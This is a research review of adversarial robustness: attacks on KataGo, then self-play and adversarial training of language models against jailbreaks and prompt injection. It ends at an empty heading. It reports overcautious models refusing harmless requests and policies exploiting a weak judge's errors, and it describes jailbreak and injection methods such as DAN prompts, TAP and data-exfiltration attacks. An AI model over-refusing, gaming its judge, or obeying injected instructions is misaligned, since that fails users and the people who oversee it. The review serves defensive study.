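Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The training resembled KataGo's own, except that the attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can do this. The attacker started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

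The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo with KataGo's search turned off. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But repeating the training against the patched program produced an attacker that used a completely different method.

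The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its network misjudges the danger, typically putting KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

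The attacker is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs. Amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker, which makes a loop of the kind Balduzzi and colleagues described. Earlier work had argued that in games like Go such loops become rarer as players get stronger. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

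Self-play had therefore produced superhuman strength without low exploitability. But the weakness was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited it before. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is identical to it. The program can then settle on a method of judging group safety that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

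### Training on examples of the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found more such positions. After this training, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

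Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later versions of KataGo. By December 2023 KataGo had received about three times as much of this training as it had by May, and the original attacker never beat it. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The researchers also trained an early attacker that had not yet learned to make rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly with more search. KataGo's network has an input that marks these forbidden moves, so missing information did not cause the mistake.

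In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the retrained cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 percent at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which makes a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

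Training on known attacks narrowed the range of attacks that still worked. One retrained attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that few other shapes still worked. But the remaining attacks were not necessarily harder to use. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy that attacker's method against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, yet beat the same version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the larger ring.

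### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers were adding attacks to its training as people found them. Tseng and colleagues made the process systematic. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. Then they froze it and trained the attacker against the new version. They repeated this cycle nine times.

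Each version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final version, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The final version was also weaker in ordinary play, winning only about a third of its games against the original KataGo, though it was still superhuman.

The ninth attacker had inherited what the previous eight learned. The researchers also trained two new attackers against the final version without giving them access to the intermediate versions. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The low win rates at 4,096 visits could mean that the defence partly worked, or only that training stopped too soon, since the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred days of computing before it suddenly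 found a strategy that worked. The ninth attacker's wins show that the final version still had weaknesses at high visit counts that the two new attackers missed.

KataGo and its attackers both made progress, rather than going in circles as a rock-paper-scissors player does. The final version of KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round, and the attackers could generally still beat older versions of KataGo. But KataGo kept meeting new variants of the same attack. Some attackers used a large group inside the ring, others used a tiny one, and some moved the ring toward the centre of the board. A human who knows how to stop one of these variants can stop nearly all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to stop each one separately, which let attackers keep finding new ones.

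### A different network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. The program's developer suggested that such a network learns to judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails for large groups. A vision transformer might avoid this, because any part of the board can influence any other within one layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer version from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human players when given a lot of search, and won two of three games against professionals.

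The transformer had never played the original attacker, but the attacker won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also tested earlier versions of the transformer and found that it became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it became stronger. An ordinary convolutional network trained for comparison showed the same trend. This is some of the clearest evidence that the problem comes from self-play, or from deep learning more generally, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

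*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and had it play the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 24 percent of 720 games, compared with 70 percent against a purely convolutional network. Both networks were small and had learned from human games instead of self-play. The researchers also did not train a new attacker against either network, and KataGo had looked equally safe after its first defence until somebody retrained the attacker.

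KataGo's volunteers have kept training it and added stronger networks in March and April 2026. The project has since released a transformer design as well, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the commercial Go-analysis service AI Sensei. There appears to be no published test of these networks against newly trained attackers. In an August 2026 livestream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that deliberately senseless play beats the best programs even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour, as 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported. His remark fits the earlier results, but it wasn't a test and doesn't show which programs are still vulnerable.

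### What attack and defence cost

The table gives computing time in days on one V100 graphics chip (GPU-days). An attacker's total includes the training of the earlier attackers it was trained from, and the next column gives only the additional training against the defended program.

| Program attacked | Program's training | Attacker's total training | Added for this target | Attacker's win rate (visits) |
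|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 | 75% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds, ninth attacker | 28,296 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 59% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds, outside attacker | 28,296 | 1,401 | 1,237 | 81% (512) |
| Transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 409 | 78% (65,536) |

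Every program except the transformer, which had very little training, took several times as much computing to train as its attacker did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. The figures for 2023 and 2024 show no such trend, since the last attacker needed the least additional training and won the most. The computing needed for one successful attack is a poor measure of a program's robustness, because it depends partly on luck. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attack on the December 2023 version needed so much partly because it had settled on a shape that was hard to improve.

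Over the nine rounds, however, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 needed to train KataGo against them. This doesn't give the defender an advantage, because a developer who wants to fix weaknesses before release has to run the attacks that find them, and has to find every serious weakness when an attacker needs only one. Three of the nine attackers also made poor progress, which gave KataGo little to learn from in the following rounds.

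Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go currently favours the attacker. None of the defended programs met even the modest standard of avoiding game-losing mistakes that an ordinary player would not make. Of the four premises in the argument for training against opponents, the second held only for the attacks used in training, and the third did not hold within nine rounds. The researchers do not rule out that the process would converge with more attacks. Because defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, they think a large enough collection might fully protect a program, and they recommend looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues proposed, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it.

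### How far the comparison with language models goes

Developers of language models face much the same test. Attackers can practise on a frozen model for as long as they like, and a model that resists last month's attacks may still be open to a slight variation. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in text, points out that retraining a detector on its attacks only leads the attacker to search again for ones that get through. Training a language model against an attacker can still help considerably. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), such training cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks from 45–62 percent to 7–25 percent.

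Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings. There are good reasons to agree. A Go attacker has at most 361 points to choose from on each turn, while a negotiator can write anything. Go's exact rules also make it clear when an attack has succeeded, but a developer may not notice when a negotiating agent has accepted a poor deal. Negotiation is also general-sum, unlike Go, so it is less clear what training should aim for.

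Go programs also have the advantage of search. KataGo can work out the consequences of a move exactly, and giving it more search lowered the win rate of every attacker that the researchers tested this way, though the rate often stayed high. A language model can reason for longer, but it has no exact rules for working out how the other party will respond.

Language may also make some defences easier. A beginner at Go can handle any version of the cyclic attack once told to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. KataGo cannot take advice in words, so its developers had to teach it with examples. Wang, Politi and colleagues put rules of this kind in their agents' prompts. Language models could avoid KataGo's main difficulty if they can apply such advice to variants they have not seen, but experiments on Go cannot settle whether they do.

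## One model trained as both attacker and defender

Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attackers in turns, freezing one side while the other learned, and suggested training both at once. Other researchers have tried this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. The payoff depends on whether the answer is harmful, and unlike the result of a Go game, that has to be judged by another model.

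Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this game in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They kept growing lists of attackers and defenders, all 3-billion-parameter models, and used the generalised double-oracle method of Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues. Conversations lasted three rounds, and a model trained on human safety judgments scored the answers. Over 15 iterations, the two sides' combined measured exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. About 10 percent of attacks still succeeded at that point, although a defender that refused everything would presumably have stopped nearly all of them.

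### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from a seed, a plain harmful or benign request from the public WildJailbreak collection. The model rewrites the seed as a trickier request with the same intent, then answers that request as the defender. In each role it reasons privately first and passes only the final text to the other role. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests.

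A judge model, WildGuard-7B, classifies the request and the response as harmful or harmless, and the response as a refusal or an answer. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses f otherwise.

| Request | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | h − f |
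| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Benign | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Benign | Refusal | h − f |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −h + f |

The attacker gets the same amounts with the signs reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both roles also gain a fixed amount if they keep their reasoning separate from their final text, and lose that amount if they don't. The attacker has one more reward term, which is positive if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the seed and negative otherwise.

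Including benign seeds prevents the defender from maximizing its reward by refusing everything. Refusal earns h + f, the highest reward available, on harmful requests but only h − f on benign ones. The attacker also rewrites benign seeds to look dangerous, which makes it harder for the defender to succeed by refusing whatever looks suspicious.

Both roles update the same weights. For each output, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is how much better the output scored than average. Liu and colleagues normalise advantages separately for each role, which they found particularly important. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins nine games in ten. The defender's average is then 0.8 and the attacker's is −0.8. A routine successful defence has an advantage of only 0.2 over the defender's average, while a rare successful attack has an advantage of 1.8 over the attacker's.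 If both roles shared an average of 0, each win would have an advantage of 1, and opposing signals pooled in this way can cancel each other out.

Reinforcement learning alone made Qwen2.5-14B worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, fell from 37 to 21 percent. The full method therefore adds supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of the original model's reasoning and answers, which raised the win rate to 38 percent.

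### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler game. The attacker can send any prompt x, and the defender gives the answer π_D(x). The judge's score r(x, π_D(x)) goes to the defender, and the attacker gets its negative. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0. The theorem is that if (π_A*, π_D*) is a Nash equilibrium, then

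r(x, π_D*(x)) ≥ 0 for every prompt x

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let V be the defender's average score at equilibrium. A defender that switched to refusing everything would score 0. No switch can help at equilibrium, so V ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending the same prompt x every time. This cannot help either, so the defender's score on x is at least V.
3. The defender therefore scores at least 0 on every prompt. An unsafe answer would score −1, so none of its answers is unsafe.

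This is the minimax guarantee with refusal as the fallback, so it covers even prompts that nobody used in training.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. A defender that refuses everything also scores 0 on every prompt, and it can be part of an equilibrium. If a refusal is the best possible answer to some prompt, the attacker can send that prompt every time, and neither side then gains by changing policy.

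The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and the argument then limits only their average score. If V is 0, the defender could answer some prompt harmfully half the time, as long as its other answers to that prompt scored 1. An attacker who kept repeating that prompt would soon get a harmful answer.

In the game that Liu and colleagues actually trained, a refusal earns h + f or h − f instead of 0. This change alone does not undermine the theorem if h is larger than f, because refusing then earns at least h − f, while a harmful answer earns at most f − h. The terms for format and for preserving intent matter more because they are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as rules about which policies each side may use, enforced approximately by the penalties, and write that the theorem then applies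 unchanged. But in step 2 of the proof, the attacker sends x every time, and an attacker that has to keep benign requests benign cannot do that if x is harmful. The proof would need a separate argument for each kind of seed.

The larger gap is that the theorem describes an equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues state, does not show that training reaches one. They cite the defender's rate of harmless answers, which settles near 100 percent during training, as evidence that training is heading in the right direction. But that rate is measured against the current attacker. KataGo did similarly well against each attacker it had just trained against, and still lost to new ones.

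### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Liu and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam, and all five became safer on most tests. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 48.9 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, down from 86.4 percent before the training. On HarmBench, a set of jailbreaks that other researchers had computed against older models, its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.8 to 16.1 percent. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model revises its prompt after each failure, fell from 30.5 to 18.5 percent.

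X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, was much harder to stop. Its success rate against the 7B model fell only from 88 to 80 percent. Liu and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, so this is a drop from 44 successes to 40, which could easily be chance. The rate fell from 76 to 66 percent against the 14B model, and only the 3B model improved a lot, with a drop from 88 to 62 percent. X-Teaming probably still works because the training game ends after one answer, so the defender isn't trained to notice where a conversation is heading.

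Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests, which is closer to standard practice. When both methods included SFT, the 14B model gave harmful answers to 50.5 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests after training on the fixed set and 37.2 percent after self-play. The seeds for training also came from WildJailbreak, so although the test prompts were different, this is a fairly easy test of whether the defence carries over.

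Self-play's advantage was much less consistent on other tests. One was DAN, a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. On DAN, self-play did very slightly worse than fixed training for all four models that started with ordinary safety training. On HarmBench's jailbreaks, it did better for two of those models and slightly worse for the other two, including the 7B model.

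SFT explains part of this. Without it, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 5.8 percent of DAN prompts after self-play and 12.4 percent after fixed training. Adding SFT raised those rates to 22.2 and 21.4 percent. The SFT examples restored the model's conversational ability but also undid much of the safety gain from self-play.

The fixed set also seems to have contained only undisguised seed requests. The self-play model therefore had two advantages, practice on disguised requests and an attacker that kept learning, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

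There is better evidence that self-play produces more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a frozen defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of each attacker's prompts by tactic. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, 86 percent of the time. The self-play attacker did not use any single tactic more than 30 percent of the time. This fits the argument for self-play, since a trick that keeps working against a frozen opponent stops working against one that learns to resist it.

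Sharing weights between the roles has a drawback, though, because the defender can't learn from attacks that the model refuses to write. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, it refused to write around a quarter of the attacks, compared with roughly one in a thousand for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which carries over into the attacking role. Llama's defence improved despite these refusals.

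### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

An attacker doesn't have to write text at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let it alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns activations into an answer, one training step has two parts:

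- find a small change δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to produce a given harmful answer
- adjust the weights so that g(f(x) + δ) produces a harmless answer instead

Activations represent a prompt more abstractly than its wording does, so Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that one change to them could stand in for many differently worded attacks. The search also takes little compute, because it follows gradients instead of looking for words. On Llama-2-7B, their method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a method that searches for strings of attack text, and the resulting model was about as robust or more robust against nearly every attack.

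When Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own, Self-RedTeam, on Llama-3.1-8B, it almost eliminated harmful answers on several tests. The rate fell from 54 to 1 percent on DAN and from 25.9 to 2.3 percent on HarmBench's jailbreaks, though it was still 13.8 percent on WildJailbreak. But the model also stopped answering almost all the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. It answered 0.4 percent of them, down from 92.4 percent, while a model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 94.8 percent.

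The 0.4 percent figure probably exaggerates how much the method makes models refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 99.8 percent compliance for Llama-3-8B on their own set of benign requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that the publicly released version answered 62 percent of the harmless XSTest questions. The model that Liu and colleagues tested also answered 82 percent of WildJailbreak's benign requests, which are written to look like jailbreaks. A model that was simply too cautious should have refused many more of those, so something particular to that model or its evaluation may explain the 0.4 percent. Even so, 62 percent is well below the 84 percent that ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored in the same paper, so the method does seem to make models refuse too much.

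### AdvGame: separate models and different payoffs

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first posted in December 2025, describes AdvGame, a method that trains the attacker and the defender as separate models at the same time. The researchers argue that a model able to write good attacks on request is already an unsafe defender.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum assumption. On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect by steering the conversation to safe information on a related subject. On a benign seed, it should help. AdvGame rewards the attacker for compliance on harmful seeds and for deflection on benign ones. If the attacker's reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither deflects nor helps. Under AdvGame's scheme, gibberish gives neither side a reward, so the attacker has to make the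 defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A separate check rejects rewrites that lose the seed's meaning.

The learning signal is a comparison, because language models are better at picking the better of two answers than at giving one answer a reliable score. The judge sees two of the defender's answers to the same prompt and picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l. In the main version of AdvGame, training then reduces the loss

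−log σ(β · log [(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) / (π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

π is the current model's probability of an answer, π_ref is the starting model's, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's increases relative to that ratio under the starting model. The attacker learns the same way from pairs of rewrites, which the judge compares using the answers they produced.

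Underneath the comparisons, each side maximises a reward R minus β times a penalty for moving away from its starting model. The researchers show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the policies are unrestricted, so that the probability of every answer can be set separately in every situation. For a given seed and prompt, the defender's best policy is

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

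The experiments use β = 0.1. At that value, if one answer's reward is 1 lower than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value. The formula does not depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt, so one can work out the defender's policy first and then the attacker's best reply to it.

But R depends on the original seed, which the real defender never sees. A disguise would hardly matter to a defender that knew the seed, and its best answer wouldn't depend on the attacker. The real defender must use the same policy for a text whether it came from a harmful seed or a benign one, and the best compromise depends on how often the attacker produces that text from each kind of seed. The proof doesn't cover this case, which is what makes jailbreaks difficult. It also doesn't show that training a neural network reaches the equilibrium.

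The experimental results are nevertheless much stronger than Self-RedTeam's. The table shows the researchers' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, in which GPT-4o judged the answers to the fixed prompts. TAP is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the method that Wang, Politi and colleagues adapted for bargaining. GCG uses access to the weights to search for character strings that often look like nonsense.

| Percent of cases | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
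|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Harmful answers: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Harmful answers: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| Successful attacks: PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Successful attacks: TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| Successful attacks: GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Benign requests answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Benign requests answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 |

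Llama-3.1-8B did less well. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6 to 6.4 percent, but the share of that collection's disguised benign requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. On DAN it improved only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent, and Self-RedTeam did better at 32.3 percent.

The new payoffs do not explain all of AdvGame's improvement. AdvGame ran on 16 graphics chips for up to two days, while Self-RedTeam used four chips of the same type for two to four hours, and AdvGame's judge for Qwen had 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Much of the improvement depended on how the models learned from the game. A variant closer to Self-RedTeam, which kept the separate models and new payoffs but used single scores and GRPO instead of comparisons, gave harmful answers 22.3 percent of the time on WildJailbreak and 14.9 percent on HarmBench.

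Another variant separates the benefit of practice on rewritten requests from the benefit of an attacker that improves, which the Self-RedTeam comparison had mixed together. In this variant, the attacker learned only to write in the required format, not to jailbreak better. The defender still reached 5.1 percent on HarmBench, almost as good as the full method's 4.7. The gap was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6 percent instead of 8.5, and on DAN, at 15.0 instead of 10.3. Practice on rewritten requests accounts for most of the gain, and an improving attacker adds a smaller amount.

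Averaging each model's weights over the course of training mattered more. AdvGame uses these running averages to generate its training prompts and answers, and keeps them as the finished models. When the researchers used the latest weights instead, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 49.5 percent. The method resembles fictitious play, which averages policies rather than weights. The GRPO variant got worse with averaging, so the benefit depends on the learning method.

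PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt their prompts to the target. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten tries at each request, succeeded 11.3 percent of the time against the defender it had trained with and 55.6 percent against the original model. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the AdvGame paper reports training a new attacker against the finished defender, which is the test that KataGo's defences failed.

### When a model decides who won

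At equilibrium, the defender is safe only by the judge's standard. If the judge labels a harmful answer harmless, the defender gets the full reward for harmlessness and, because the game is zero-sum, the attacker loses. Training then makes that answer more likely, and the attacker gets no reward for finding similar cases. The attacker is instead rewarded when the judge makes the less dangerous mistake of labeling a harmless answer harmful.

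Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. When they scored this model with WildGuard, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was even lower, at 44.1 percent. The PAIR and X-Teaming evaluations also used judges that had played no part in training. These results make it unlikely that the gains came only from the model learning WildGuard's quirks, though different judges can make the same mistakes.

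The size of the gains still depends on the evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that the 7B model's rate of harmful answers on DAN fell from 39.0 to 22.2 percent. AdvGame tested the released 7B model using GPT-4o to judge harmfulness instead of refusal, and found no improvement on DAN. Both evaluations found an improvement on WildJailbreak.

AdvGame's variants also show how a weak judge affects training. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, rewards were higher than in the main version, but harmful answers rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent on WildJailbreak and from 4.7 to 14.1 percent on HarmBench, so selecting by reward would have picked the worse defender. A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than the 32-billion-parameter one, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models were exploiting the smaller judge's weaknesses. Bargaining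 and auctions avoid this problem when the players' costs and values are known, because each side's surplus can then be calculated from the deal.

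## Adversarial training of deployed agents against prompt injection

It is easier to judge whether an attack succeeded when its goal is to make an agent do something rather than say something, because ordinary code can check whether the agent did it. Prompt injection is the main attack of this kind. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or the output of a tool, and an agent working for somebody else reads and obeys them. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might read a malicious e-mail and forward the user's private e-mails to the attacker.

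This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in the same context and does not perfectly separate instructions from data. An indirect prompt injection is hidden in retrieved material. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat and tries to override rules set by the company that runs the agent.

### Fixed and re-optimised attacks on Gemini

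*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. In the tests, the conversation contains a private detail such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls a function that sends the number to the attacker. The attacker cannot see the conversation, so the same text has to work across hundreds of different conversations. Finding a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

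To build the training data, the researchers first generated a varied set of conversations, tools and private details. They then ran automated searches for texts that fooled the model, and had a language model write thousands more using those as examples. For each successful attack, they added an explicit warning to the prompt to get a safe answer, and kept only answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, combined with reinforcement learning on the attacks.

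Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 fixed prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent against Gemini 2.5. They then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the best text each search found. TAP is the tree search that Wang, Politi and colleagues adapted for bargaining. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random strings and keeps those that raise the chance of success.

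| Search | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Random strings almost stopped working, but TAP, which writes ordinary language, still succeeded in more than half of the e-mail tests and nearly all the calendar tests. The training had included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool. But unfamiliar tools do not explain why these results differ from those of the fixed test, because all five tools in that test were also absent from training. Finding TAP's best texts took 2,160 queries in each setting, down from 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

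Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the added capability made the natural-language attacks harder to defend against, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They found no noticeable loss of ordinary usefulness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard.

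### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once attackers adapted to them.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar test with eight defences around Gemini 2.0, such as filters for suspicious text and a second model that checks whether the agent's response fits the user's request. They used three methods to search for attacks against each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised against the defended model did at least as well as attacks optimised against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, and the researchers suspect that the defence gave the search poor feedback without removing the weakness. A developer who searches only against the defended model could therefore conclude that it is safe when the search has simply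 missed attacks that work.

One of the most effective defences was a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 with this warning only 10.8 percent of the time, even when the search could adapt to it. Against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 6.2 percent of the time with the warning and 94.6 percent without it. The latter figure is disappointing because Gemini 2.5 had been trained to imitate answers given under the same warning. The warning can also get in the way when users want an agent to share private information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it is too well suited to the simple one-step attacks they used.

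The position of instructions in the prompt may matter too. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved text, helped only a little. Wang, Politi and colleagues put their bargaining rules at the top of the prompt, so such rules might work better after the counterparty's latest message.

### Training the attacker as well

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act in response, and the attacker uses this to revise the injection several times. OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over outside attackers.

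Whenever the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, focusing on attacks the current one fails to resist, and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards. After one such discovery, it released a new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI gave no success rates and wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger version in *GPT-Red*. Their attacker, also called GPT-Red, was trained from GPT-5.5 with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Each round of training has five steps.

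1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place where an outsider's text could enter, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
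4. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI calls this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models, as they are in AdvGame. Rewarding the defender for finishing the task serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's benign requests, because an agent that stops working at the first suspicious sentence receives less reward.

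In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training against many defenders encouraged attackers to look for each defender's weaknesses. Attacks that an early attacker found against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight. This supports Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues' argument for training against a population of opponents.

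In smaller experiments on direct injection, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so training did not cycle. Defenders were also more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could test and revise its attempts. AdvGame had found a smaller benefit from training against an attacker that improves.

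### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

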